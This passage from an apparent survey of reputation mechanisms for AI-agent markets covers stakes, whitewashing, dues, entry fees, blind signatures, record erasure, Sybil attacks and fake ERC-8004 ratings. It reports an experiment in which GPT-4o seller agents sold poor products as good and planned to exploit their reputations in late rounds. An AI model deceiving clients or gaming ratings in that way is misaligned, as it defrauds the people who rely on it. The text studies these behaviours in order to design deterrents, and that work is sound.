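Gatta and colleagues prove that an agent's temptation to cheat rises with its reputation if a small improvement in its record adds more to what the agent can steal than it could add to the value of staying honest. This condition is generally hard to check because it depends on bounds for $V$, but it becomes simple when scores change very slowly.

In the limit where $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are zero, an honest agent keeps its present volume for good, so its fees are worth $fv/(1-\delta)$. A thief gets $\theta v$ at once and stays at the volume of a newcomer. Without a stake, temptation therefore grows with reputation if

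$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\delta}.$$

In words, the agent can steal more than all the fees it expects to earn from the same volume. With a stake, the condition becomes

$$(\theta-\kappa_S)(1-\delta) - f + a\kappa_S > 0.$$

The purchasing agent can steal ten months' worth of fees. A better record makes theft more attractive if the agent expects to stay in business for less than ten months, and less attractive if it expects to last longer.

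This shows only whether temptation rises or falls. Whether a particular agent steals also depends on how much it costs to return and how much the agent would earn under a new identity. The table applies the limiting formula to agents that charge 5% and can steal half their monthly volume, assuming a new identity attracts $1,000 of business a month.

| Expected time in business | Returning costs $5,000 | Returning is free |
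|---|---|---|
| 5 months ($\delta = 0.8$) | Agents handling more than about $19,200 a month steal | All agents steal |
| 20 months ($\delta = 0.95$) | No agent steals | Agents handling less than about $19,000 a month steal |

In the top left cell, an agent handling $100,000 a month expects $25,000 in fees but could net about $45,000 by stealing. An agent handling $10,000 a month expects $2,500 in fees, but it could steal only $5,000, and the cost of returning would cancel that gain.

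In the bottom right cell, the agent handling $10,000 a month expects $10,000 in fees. It could instead take $5,000 immediately, and later steal about $500 a month under a series of new names, which is worth another $9,500, for a total of $14,500. The agent handling $100,000 a month would give up $100,000 in fees to do the same, so it stays honest.

Gatta and colleagues also solve the full model numerically on a grid of 300 scores by 300 levels of maturity. Their baseline has $\theta = 0.7$ and $f = 0.06$. With $\delta = 0.9$ and both update weights at 0.001, the results match the formula closely. Without a stake, temptation rises with reputation, and some agents steal while others don't. Raising the stake makes temptation fall with reputation instead, and a large enough stake stops theft at every record.

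At a weight of 0.001, though, an old rating takes about 690 periods to lose half its influence. The formula fits less well as the weight rises through 0.01 and 0.1 to 0.2, at which point a rating loses half its influence in about three periods. Temptation can then rise with reputation over part of the scale and fall over another part. Many practical scoring rules update at roughly these faster rates, so the formula is more useful for identifying which forces matter than for predicting which agents will steal.

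A more basic limitation is that clients in the model respond to the record in a fixed way. If agents with excellent records regularly stole the money, clients would presumably learn to entrust less to them, and $v$ would stop rising so steeply. That would reduce the temptation for these agents to cheat, but it would also reduce the reward for earning a good record.

### Whether the thief keeps its record

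In the model, an agent that steals either keeps its identity and receives a bad rating, or has to start again under a new identity with almost no score or maturity.

An agent that cheats can lose far less business if it keeps its name than if it is forced to restart. Suppose an agent has a score of $F = 0.95$ and a fully mature record ($M = 1$), and new ratings have a weight of 0.1. If it steals, keeps its name and gets the worst possible rating, its score falls to 0.855. With the volume function from the paper's numerical work, $v = \sqrt{FM}$, it loses only about 5% of its business. If it had to restart at $F = M = 0.01$, it would lose about 99%.

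Gatta and colleagues prove that, if the values of future records are held fixed, theft is at least as tempting when the agent keeps the better of the two records as when it is forced to restart. In the full numerical solution, where those values adjust, forced restarts generally leave fewer records at which the agent gains from theft.

A scoring rule that treats a theft as one more bad mark is a weak deterrent, especially for an agent with a long record. Somebody has to establish that a theft occurred and stop the agent from using its old record. Otherwise the operator can keep the damaged record or switch to a fresh identity, whichever is worth more.

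### How large a stake has to be

The simplest way to set a stake is to make theft unprofitable within a single period. A thief gets $(\theta-\kappa_S)v-\kappa_R$, while an honest agent gets $(f-a\kappa_S)v$ before paying for quality. The gap in favour of theft is widest at the largest possible volume, $v(1,1)$. Setting the two payoffs equal there gives what Gatta and colleagues call the myopic staking threshold:

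$$\bar\kappa_S = \frac{\theta - f - \kappa_R/v(1,1)}{1-a}.$$

For the purchasing agent, let one unit of money be $100,000, so that $v(1,1) = 1$ and the $5,000 cost of returning is $\kappa_R = 0.05$. With $\theta = 0.5$, $f = 0.05$ and $a = 0.02$, the threshold is $0.40/0.98$, or about 0.41, so the agent would have to deposit about $41,000. It would then make about $4,200 this month whether it stole or not.

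The threshold is called myopic because it ignores everything after the current period. An agent that expects to stay in business can be deterred with a smaller stake. In the slow-updating limit, a stake of about 22% is enough if the agent expects five more months in business, and no stake is necessary if it expects twenty. But an agent whose trust is exhausted may still steal even when its stake is above the threshold. It may accept a loss this month to restart if a fresh identity is worth much more than its present record.

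The formula also assumes that a thief always loses its stake. If clients could prove only half of all thefts, the threshold for the purchasing agent would be 0.40/0.48, or 83% of its volume.

Honest agents pay for this protection too. At 2% a month, a $41,000 stake costs the purchasing agent about $820 a month, or a sixth of its fees. Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake also reduces effort among agents that never steal, because it makes extra business less profitable and so makes a better score less valuable. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft.

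For a very long-lived agent, a larger stake can increase the temptation to steal. If the agent expects to last 100 months, each extra dollar of stake costs a thief $1 but costs an honest agent $2 over its lifetime. In the slow-updating limit, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief, provided the stake is smaller than the sum the agent can steal and $a$ is below $f$. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens with stakes above that sum, where the cost of locking up money could exceed the fee.

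Some designs require very large stakes. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, would require an agent in a high-risk job worth $100,000 to lock up about $376,000 until the job was finished. Even a stake of $324,000 would cost about $89 a day in lost returns, while the computing for a task typically costs a dollar or less. Only operators with cheap capital could afford to take part, although the proposal suggests that smaller operators could pool their money.

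Some experimental evidence suggests that stakes reduce cheating by language-model agents. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, over ten rounds. Selling a poor product as a good one earned $6 a unit, and selling a good product honestly earned $4. Buyers could leave ratings in both versions of the market, but in one version sellers could also stake $8 on the truth of a claim, which buyers could challenge for $1. A staked lie earned less than an honest sale if buyers challenged more than a quarter of such lies.

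Across five runs of each version, the average number of fraudulent sales fell from 46 out of 357 to 14 out of 462. Lei and colleagues also probed the sellers' intentions in the ratings-only market. All the sellers planned to exploit the final rounds, when ratings would no longer matter, and about 23% also planned to build a reputation on cheap sales and exploit it on expensive ones.

However, these sellers had little reason to protect their ratings in any round. Prices were fixed and buyers bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales. A seller that followed its instructions to care only about profit would have cheated every time. The actual rate was about 13%, which suggests that GPT-4o had some reluctance to cheat that didn't come from the market's incentives. The experiment supports the use of stakes, but it can't show how well reputation works when customers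 act on it.

### Why good reputations wear out

An agent with a good record can also exploit it gradually, by cutting corners on one job after another. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies whether a reputation can survive this when clients have only imperfect evidence of an agent's conduct.

In their model, an agent is permanently either a committed type, which always behaves the same way, or a normal type like Levine's. Clients see the whole public history, but any signal can follow any conduct, so no single signal proves anything. If the committed type always takes care and a normal agent would not in a one-off deal, then clients dealing with a normal agent will, with probability one, eventually become almost certain that it is normal.

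Suppose an auditing agent gets good marks for 90% of its careful audits and 60% of its careless ones. Clients are 99.9% sure that the agent is the committed type, which is always careful, and think a normal agent would always be careless. A bad mark reduces their confidence only to 99.6%. One careless job therefore barely harms the agent's reputation, and it saves computing time.

But the bad marks accumulate. If the agent is careless on every job, clients will need only about 22 jobs on average before they consider the two types equally likely. If it is careless on one job in ten, it gets bad marks on 13% of jobs instead of 10%. Clients who know what to look for would need about 1,500 jobs to reach the same point.

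Cripps and colleagues prove the general result by contradiction. If clients never discovered that the agent is normal, the two types would have to produce the same pattern of signals in the long run. Clients would then expect careful work from both and treat the agent accordingly. But a normal agent would gain by being careless with such clients, and the two types' signals would no longer match.

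This can take a long time, and a patient agent can profit from its good name in the meantime. The theorem doesn't apply if clients observe conduct perfectly and the committed type always does the same thing, because a single lapse would then expose a normal agent, and the fear of exposure can keep it careful permanently.

Reputations can also last if clients keep having reason to doubt which type of agent they face. Cripps and colleagues suggest models in which types change over time, as they do in Levine's. An operator that replaces its agent's underlying model every few months may create this doubt. Clients then have to keep learning about the agent, so new marks continue to matter.

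Another solution is to limit what clients can see. In *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2010), a central mechanism observes all past signals but publishes only one of a limited number of ratings. If there is some chance that the seller is a committed type, a suitable system can sustain an equilibrium in which the seller does almost as well as if it could bind itself to the best conduct, whatever has happened before. A marketplace company could run such a system because it controls the data, but on a public blockchain anyone can reconstruct the full record from old entries.

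### Incentives at the top and the bottom of the scale

Gatta and colleagues find that agents that never steal put in less effort as their score rises, because each further improvement brings in less new business. They put in more effort as their record grows longer, because a better score attracts more clients when there is more evidence behind it. An agent with a poor score and a long record would therefore work hardest.

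That is almost the opposite of the reputation trap, in which agents with bad records stop trying. A low-scoring agent has a reason to try harder only if somebody will rate the result. In Gatta and colleagues' model, good work improves the score at the same rate however little business the agent has, but in Levine's, hardly anyone notices the good work of an agent without clients.

The result on maturity also depends on the scoring rule. Gatta and colleagues give each new rating the same weight, no matter how many came before it. In a plain average, a long record dilutes each new rating, so maturity would weaken the incentive to take care, much as it does in the work of Cripps and colleagues.

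Theft by a low-scoring agent does less damage because clients can see its score and few trust it with much money. A client who refuses to deal with any agent scoring below 0.7 avoids these agents but has no protection against theft by an agent scoring 0.95.

The remedies also differ. Making it expensive to return, such as by charging newcomers dues, mainly deters agents that handle little money. In the five-month row of the table, a $5,000 cost stops the small agents from stealing but not the large ones. To stop the large agents, clients can reduce the amount those agents hold at one time. If clients paid the purchasing agent in smaller instalments, so that it never held more than a quarter of a month's money, it could steal only $25,000. That equals the fees it expects over five months, so the cost of returning would make theft a loss.

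## Whitewashing: escaping a bad record under a new name

In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a thief pays a fixed cost to get back into business. On an open registry, this cost may be only a few cents. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that operators had registered 530,266 agent identities under ERC-8004 by 1 September 2026, but a registry entry is no evidence of a distinct operator. An operator whose auditing agent has ten bad marks can register the same software, model and instructions again, and clients will see an agent with no history.

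Whitewashing means escaping a bad record by taking a new name. For a capable agent in a reputation trap, it may be the only way back into the market. But every agent has the same option, which weakens the incentive to do the job properly in the first place.

As before, an agent takes care if $c \le q(V_H - V_L)$: the cost of care must not exceed the chance $q$ of a bad mark times the continuation value that the mark destroys. If new names are free, $V_L$ can't fall below $V_0$, the continuation value of a newcomer, because an agent that would do worse than $V_0$ under its old name will take a new one. The condition becomes

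$$c \le q(V_H - V_0).$$

If clients treat newcomers just as well as they treat established agents, then $V_0 = V_H$, and no agent has a reason to take care, no matter how often clients detect carelessness.

Suppose instead that clients expect two free audits from every new auditing agent. With the auditing agent's usual numbers ($c = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.9$), an agent that takes a new name earns $-0.4$ instead of 0.6 in each of the next two periods, a discounted loss of $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$. Care is then worthwhile if clients detect about one careless job in four, compared with one in thirteen when names are permanent and clients never forgive. The free audits create the gap between $V_H$ and $V_0$, but honest newcomers must do them too, because clients can't tell them from cheats with new names.

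### Punishment with fixed names and with free ones

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation a market can sustain when names are free. In their model, many players meet in random pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one player's payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
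| Defect | 2 | 0 |

At the end of each period, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives, so a player lasts $1/\alpha$ periods on average. Everyone can see each name's past actions. If players can change names, changing is free, and a player with a new name looks exactly like a new arrival.

With fixed names, players can sustain cooperation by following a mild rule, which is to cooperate with everyone except a player who broke this rule in the last period. A player who defects gains 1 today. If it is still in the market tomorrow, its next partner defects and it loses 2. Defecting brings no net gain as long as $1 \le 2(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of players who leave each period, so everyone cooperates if that share is at most half. Mistakes do little harm because each one leads to a single period of punishment. If players accidentally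 do the opposite of what they intended with probability $\varepsilon$, the average payoff is still at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

Free names destroy this equilibrium. A player can defect, take a new name and meet a partner who cooperates with it as a newcomer.

One response is to punish everybody. All players cooperate until somebody defects, and then they all defect forever. A new name gives no protection, because the punishment isn't attached to any name. In theory, this sustains full cooperation if at most half the players leave each period. But one lost connection that looks like a defection would end cooperation for good. In a market of 1,000 agents that each make one mistake in 10,000 jobs, this would happen after ten periods on average. A single malicious participant could also bring the market down.

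A more forgiving version returns to cooperation after a fixed number of periods. This helps in a small group, but in a large market someone makes a new mistake in almost every period, so the punishment rarely stops.

### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to make a name with a good history worth more than a new one. They call the rule "paying your dues":

- Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans in good standing.
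- When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates. The veteran defects in a share $p$ of periods, chosen by a public lottery, and cooperates in the rest.
- Everyone defects against a player who has broken these rules, so that player does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

To see how large $p$ has to be, take a veteran who cheats another veteran and gains 1. With probability $1-\alpha$ it is still in the market next period, now as a newcomer. If it meets a veteran in a period when dues are payable, it gets $-1$ instead of 1. If it meets a newcomer in such a period, it gets 1, whereas a veteran would have got 2. In a large market with few mistakes, a share $\alpha$ of the players are newcomers, so the expected loss is

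$$(1-\alpha)\,p\,[2(1-\alpha) + \alpha] = (1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)\,p.$$

This has to be at least 1, so the smallest sufficient value is $p = 1/[(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)]$.

Each defection against a newcomer reduces the pair's total payoff by 1, since the two players get 2 and $-1$ instead of 1 each. A share $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ of all players are veterans facing a newcomer, so the average payoff per period is

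$$1 - \alpha(1-\alpha)\,p = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}.$$

| Share leaving each period, $\alpha$ | Periods in which veterans defect against newcomers | Average payoff per period | Average loss over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.889 | 0.56 |

Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better. A stable arrangement here is one that survives a small rate of mistakes in a market so large that mistakes happen constantly. The proof covers $\alpha$ below 0.3. With fixed names, the corresponding limit is 1.

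The proof starts from the fact that veterans must on average earn enough more than newcomers to deter veterans from cheating and returning under new names. The market has to treat newcomers in general worse than veterans, although ideally only returning cheats would suffer. Charging dues only after a period in which somebody defected would not avoid this, because in a market of 1,000 agents with an error rate of 1%, almost every period has a defection. A rule based on the total number of defections would also give an individual very little reason to behave, because one player's choice barely changes the total.

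The rest of the proof shows that dues do this with the smallest loss in total payoff. When a veteran defects against a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1. Both changes widen the gap between them, and the pair loses only 1 in total. If two newcomers defect against each other, they lose 2 between them and no veteran gains. Defections between veterans, or by newcomers against veterans, narrow the gap.

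Friedman and Resnick point out that a slow start, in which newcomers deal with each other for small sums until they have built up a reputation, wastes more than a transfer from newcomers to veterans. Testing a new agent with a free audit is close to a transfer, because the client gets something useful. Capping the size of the agent's jobs wastes more, because it only prevents deals that might have gone well.

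Newcomers had to accept worse terms in online trading long before there were AI agents. eBay sellers sometimes waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without an established reputation had to send their card first.

### Who bears the loss

The average payoff is 0.947 instead of 1, and newcomers bear nearly all of this loss in their first period. When $\alpha = 0.1$, a newcomer expects to lose 1.05 in that period, which makes its expected payoff slightly negative. It then gains about 0.06 per period by defecting against later newcomers, so it needs about 18 more periods to recover its initial loss, and only about 15% of players last that long. The average player loses about half a unit over its lifetime, but a player who leaves after one period recovers none of its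 initial loss.

A market with high turnover loses more per period. If operators replace their agents every five periods instead of every ten, the loss roughly doubles, from 5% to 11% of the possible gains.

The dues must also be at least as large as the gain from cheating. In this model, a player gains only 1 by cheating, the same as it earns from one period of cooperation, but the purchasing agent from the previous section could steal ten months' worth of fees. If reputation alone had to deter it, a new agent of this kind would have to work at a loss until it had given up at least ten months of fees, which few honest operators would accept.

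Other assumptions probably make the bound too optimistic for real markets. Everyone in the model sees every action, so a cheat always loses its reputation. If clients detect only some of the cheating, dues have to be higher. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so an operator who has ruined one name can buy another with a good record. The operator should have to pay roughly what such a record costs to build, but could go back to work without delay.

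### Entry fees

A market can charge a fee for each new name instead. Clients can then trust newcomers from the first job, because a cheat who comes back under a new name has to pay again. The fee transfers money without preventing any good deals, so the average payoff can in principle return to 1. A long registration form would also deter cheats, but it would waste everybody's time.

If the market shares the fees among existing members, agents have a reason to stay just to collect their share, and operators who expect a short stay won't get their money back. If the market keeps the fees, some honest operators will stay out. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with players who differ in how much money matters to them. Let $\alpha = 0.1$, so an honest player earns 10 over an average lifetime. Suppose losing one unit of money hurts a poor player by 1 and a rich player by 0.01. A rich player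 who cheats gains 1 and has to pay the fee again with probability 0.9, so the fee must be at least $1/(0.9 \times 0.01)$, or about 111, to deter cheating. No poor player would pay 111 to earn 10. With a fee of 5, poor players would join and behave well, but rich players would keep cheating and rejoining.

The same difficulty arises when operators are equally rich but their agents handle different amounts of money. A fee high enough to deter the theft of $50,000 would shut out a data service that sells answers for a cent each. But an entry fee, unlike a stake, works without a judge. Friedman and Resnick consider this an important advantage online, where people often distrust central authorities.

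### Starting everyone at the bottom

A scoring rule can also remove the motive for changing names. In the simple formula used so far, a newcomer has a score of 1/2, so any agent below 1/2 gains by starting again. The system in *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities* (Yu and Singh, 2000) has the same weakness. Agents rate each other from $-1$ to 1, starting at 0. With a reward of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.2, two of the values Yu and Singh try, an agent that cheats the same client twice falls to $-0.36$. It then needs nine good dealings to get back to 0, or it can return there immediately by taking a new name.

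Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management through Reputation Mechanisms*, avoided this in a system called Sporas. Scores run from 0 to 3,000, newcomers start at 0, and no score ever falls below that. After each transaction, the other party gives a rating $W$ between 0.1 for terrible and 1 for perfect, and the score $R$ changes to

$$R' = R + \frac{1}{N}\,\Phi(R)\,R_{\text{rater}}\left(W - \frac{R}{3000}\right).$$

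$N$ is roughly the number of recent ratings that count, and $R_{\text{rater}}$ is the rater's own score, so established users have more influence. The factor $\Phi(R)$ is close to 1 for most users and falls to 1/2 at the top of the scale, which makes very high scores change more slowly. The term in brackets compares the new rating with the rating expected from the user's current score.

With $N = 10$ and raters with a score of 1,500, a newcomer that gets the worst possible rating, 0.1, rises from 0 to 15. If it keeps cheating everyone, its score rises slowly towards 300, where the expected rating is also 0.1. A new name would put it back at 0, so it has no reason to take one. It can also recover almost as fast as a beginner can rise, because a perfect rating adds 135 points at a score of 300 and 150 points at 0. Zacharia and Maes wanted this property, which a plain average lacks, so that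 users with a bad start would not be tempted to drop their names.

But a cheat with a score of 300 stays at 300 if it cheats again. The rule removes the motive to change names by making the old name as worthless as a new one. Since the agent has nothing to lose under either name, it will behave well only if raising its score is worth the cost. If clients hire only agents with scores above 2,000, an agent starting from 0 needs about 22 perfect ratings. At the costs assumed for the auditing agent, even nine free audits were too many to be worth doing. An honest newcomer would then be in the same position as an agent with exhausted trust, and its operator would not enter the market.

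Zacharia and Maes acknowledge that Sporas treats all new users "very unfavorably" and call this the drawback of total anonymity. They add that a user with a long history of poor ratings might still want a new name, since other users can see that the low score is well established. But a user who plans to keep cheating gains little by switching, because beginners fare just as badly. In one of their simulations, 100 users needed about 16 ratings each before the typical error in their scores fell to a tenth of the scale. Until then, many honest newcomers have lower scores than they deserve.

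### One name per person

The remaining remedy is to stop people from getting a second name. Requiring real names would do this, but Friedman and Resnick wanted to keep anonymity for people such as members of an AIDS support group. They proposed a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person at most one for each area of activity, such as a particular auction site, and nobody can connect it to the person's real identity.

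Players can still use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does. Choosing the special identifier therefore amounts to a promise not to come back under another name. In equilibrium everyone makes that promise, newcomers owe no dues, and the mild rule for fixed names works again. The average payoff returns to 1, apart from mistakes, and poor players can afford to take part.

The intermediary has to check that a person is asking for the first time without learning which identifier the person will use. Friedman and Resnick do this with a **blind signature**, which they compare to signing a sealed envelope that has carbon paper inside:

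1. The user creates a new pair of cryptographic keys. The public key will serve as the identifier.
2. The user disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random factor, and signs the request with a key tied to their real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has never asked before, and signs the disguised key.
4. The user removes the random factor. What remains is a valid signature on the new public key, which the intermediary has never seen.

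In the widely used RSA system, the intermediary signs a number $m$ by raising it to a secret power $s$, and anyone can check the result with a matching public power $e$. The user sends $m r^e$, where $r$ is random. The intermediary returns $(m r^e)^s$, which equals $m^s r$ because the two powers cancel out. Dividing by $r$ leaves $m^s$, the signature the user wanted. (All of these calculations use remainders after division by a fixed large number.)

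An intermediary could still guess who is behind an identifier if it appears in the market just after somebody requested one, so cautious users should wait a random time before using theirs. People can also borrow a friend's identity to get a second identifier. Each area can have only one intermediary, unless competitors share their lists of who has already applied. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the monopoly and auditing the winner.

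Somebody also has to decide how wide an area each identifier should cover. If one identifier covers the whole internet, a cheat can't start again under a new name, but anyone can connect activities that a person would like to keep apart. Narrower areas protect privacy but let a cheat start again in each one. For example, an operator whose agents ran a dishonest auditing service could open a translation service with a clean record.

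The scheme assumes that each participant has one real identity. That is roughly true of people, but a company can run thousands of agents, and its owner can set up another company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes binding each agent to a verified human principal. The binding would have to persist when the operator sets up a new company, or whitewashing would still be possible at slightly greater expense.

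### When agents can erase single marks

An agent that takes a new name loses its good ratings as well as its bad ones. It would do better to remove only the bad ones, for instance by paying dissatisfied clients to withdraw their ratings. An agent that keeps its own signed references can achieve the same result by showing clients only the favourable ones.

In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) study a very large population that plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each player sees only a record of its partner's own past actions. If players can erase each new entry in their records after seeing it, the only strict equilibrium, meaning one where any player would do worse by departing from its strategy, is for everyone to always defect. This holds however the records are kept.

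To see why, consider the players whose records earn them the best treatment. Good conduct can't improve their position enough to matter, and they can erase the evidence of bad conduct, so they defect. Their partners can tell from their records that they will. But in any strict equilibrium with some cooperation, players known to defect are treated worse than those who cooperate, so they can't be getting the best treatment. This is a contradiction, so nobody cooperates in a strict equilibrium.

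*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) has a more hopeful result for a seller who deals with a series of buyers. The seller is either honest or an opportunist. An honest seller always supplies good products and never erases anything, while an opportunist can erase the evidence of each sale for less than it costs to supply a good product. Buyers see the remaining record, but not how many sales are missing or how long the seller has been in business.

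In every equilibrium, buyers trust a seller more as its clean record gets longer. An opportunist randomises between good and bad products until its clean record reaches a certain length, and then always supplies bad products. That length grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-\delta)$, so a patient opportunist may build its reputation over many sales.

The possibility of honest sellers explains most of the difference between these results. When Pei removes honest sellers from the model, the opportunist always supplies bad products, for much the same reason as in the work of Clark and colleagues. Buyers know that a seller with the best possible record has nothing more to gain and will cheat, so they don't trust it, and nobody has a reason to build such a record. If some sellers are honest, a long clean record is evidence of honesty, so buyers can sensibly trust its owner even though they know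 that an opportunist with the same record would cheat them. Opportunists then behave well to build a long clean record and gain that trust.

Clark and colleagues also consider only strict equilibria, which rules out randomisation, whereas Pei's opportunist has to randomise. But this alone can't explain the difference, because Pei also allows randomisation in the version without honest sellers, and good conduct still disappears.

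Even with honest sellers in the market, reputation is worth little to a seller with a very long life. A seller with three good marks might be an honest one making its fourth sale or an opportunist making its four-hundredth, having erased the rest. The longer sellers last, the more common such opportunists become, and the longer a record has to be before buyers trust it. Pei proves that if sellers live long enough, an opportunist's average payoff is at most $(1-\delta)k/\delta$ per period, where $k$ is the cost of erasing a sale. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$, that is 0.02, compared with 1 for a seller who could credibly promise to be honest. The share of sales in which an opportunist supplies good products also tends to zero as its life gets longer, because it needs only a limited number of good marks.

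Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, extends the analysis to a market in which both sides live for many periods, both can erase evidence from their records, and nobody is honest by nature. An agent can always keep its present record by defecting and erasing the evidence, so the payoff it can expect from future periods never falls. That payoff has to rise each time to make the agent cooperate, which can happen only a limited number of times before it reaches its maximum. With Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, an agent that lasts 1,000 periods on average and values income next period at 95% of income now would cooperate in at most about 6% of periods.

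Agents with moderately long lives can still cooperate some of the time, provided that cooperating lowers their payoff less when the other side defects. In the equilibrium Pei constructs, agents are "juniors" until they first cooperate and "seniors" afterward. Juniors always cooperate with seniors, and seniors defect against everybody. This resembles paying dues, except that seniors never have to cooperate again. If agents live too long, nearly all of them are seniors, and there are too few juniors to exploit for becoming a senior to be worthwhile.

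Both of Pei's models depend on clients not knowing how many transactions are missing from a record. A public blockchain could provide some of that information. Under ERC-8004, revoked feedback stays visible, and anyone can compare an agent's incoming payments with its ratings. Three good ratings from 400 payments look quite different from three good ratings from four. The comparison is only a rough guide, because many satisfied clients never leave a rating, and an operator can make payments to its own agent.

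## Sybil attacks and false ratings

An operator that can pay its own agent can also rate it. Suppose the operator of a careless auditing agent opens fifty new wallets, and each wallet buys a cheap audit and leaves a perfect rating. A client reading the record sees what look like fifty satisfied customers. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* uses that name for one party forging many identities. The paper discusses networks that store copies of a file on several computers in case one of them fails or cheats. The copies give no protection if all the computers are actually the same machine. Similarly, fifty ratings are no better than one if they all come from the same operator.

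An operator can use false identities to raise its own agent's score with praise or lower a competitor's with slander. It can also build up a good record to sell. A sold record misleads clients even if every rating in it is honest, because the ratings describe the previous owner's conduct.

### Why a network can't count its members

The obvious defence is to allow each party only one identity. Douceur examined whether a network can enforce this without a central authority that certifies identities. Members can test newcomers by giving each one a task that uses up a scarce resource, such as a computing puzzle with a time limit. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that is a hobbyist with a laptop, a company with a thousand times as much computing power can pass under a thousand names. All the tests must also run at the same time, because otherwise even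 a laptop can solve the puzzles one after another and acquire any number of identities.

Members could instead admit anyone that, say, three existing members vouch for, but then three dishonest members can let in as many false identities as they like. An attacker can also exploit timing. If newcomers need five vouchers and 100 honest members test them at different times, a single weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of five members and get 20 identities admitted.

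Douceur concluded that large networks can't realistically rule out false identities without a certifying authority. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers rely on such an authority. A market without one must expect false identities and choose a scoring rule that gives them little influence.

### Scores that extra identities can't raise

A scoring rule is Sybil-proof if no agent can improve its position by creating more identities and ratings among them. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric rule has this property. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so renaming the agents doesn't change anyone's score. Averages, counts of good marks and the simple formula used so far are all symmetric.

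In a small example, buyer B trusts client C, who has rated two auditors, A and M, with higher numbers meaning more trust. M then creates a false copy of everyone in the market, including itself, and copies the ratings too.

| Real ratings | Copies run by M |
|---|---|
| B rates C: 5 | B′ rates C′: 5 |
| C rates A: 4 | C′ rates A′: 4 |
| C rates M: 1 | C′ rates M′: 1 |

Swapping the real names with the copies would leave the pattern unchanged, so any symmetric rule must give A′ the same score as A. M now owns an auditor, A′, that ties with the best one in the market despite never having had a real client. The only symmetric rules that escape this attack give everybody the same score, which makes them useless.

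Now suppose B calculates its own scores and treats each rating as a pipe with a limited capacity. An agent's score is the maximum flow, the largest amount that can pass from B to that agent through all the pipes together. A gets 4 and M gets 1. The copies get nothing, because no pipe leads to them from B. M can connect them by rating A′ at 1,000, but only 1 unit reaches M from outside, so no identity that M owns can score more than 1, however many there are. That limit rises only if C, or someone else B trusts, rates M more highly.

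This rule isn't symmetric, because B knows which of the two buyers it is. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which scores based on paths or flows are Sybil-proof. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) later proposed stricter requirements for networks whose members do work for one another. The drawback of such scores is that an agent no longer has a single public score, so it may have a good one for one buyer and none for another.

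### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, keeps a single public score and breaks the symmetry differently. It first rescales each peer's ratings of others so that they add up to 1. Each peer then passes its own trust on to others in those proportions, and the calculation repeats until the totals settle. A rating therefore counts for more if it comes from a peer that others trust. At every step, a share $a$ of all trust goes back to a fixed list of pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders. If $C$ is the table of rescaled ratings, $t$ the list of current scores and $p$ the list of pre-trusted peers' shares, each step computes

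$$t_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,C^{T}t + a\,p.$$

Suppose a group of Sybils rate only one another, and honest peers mistakenly give the group 1% of their trust. Without pre-trusted peers, trust enters the group at every step and never leaves, so the group eventually holds all of it. If $a = 0.1$ and the pre-trusted peers are all honest, a tenth of the group's trust leaves at every step. The group's share then settles at 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, however many members it has.

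The protection comes from naming particular peers. If the same tenth went back to all identities equally, the rule would be symmetric again, and a group with 90% of the identities would hold about 91% of the trust. A marketplace company can choose the pre-trusted peers, but nobody has the authority to choose them on an open registry. An attacker also gains a lot by deceiving or bribing a peer on the list.

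### Fake ratings on ERC-8004

ERC-8004 leaves readers to decide whose ratings to count. To find out how many ratings are genuine, Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They traced each reviewer's wallet back to the address that first sent it money for transaction fees, and flagged groups of reviewers whose wallets had the same source. The last row of the table covers only agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings.

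| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score after removal | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

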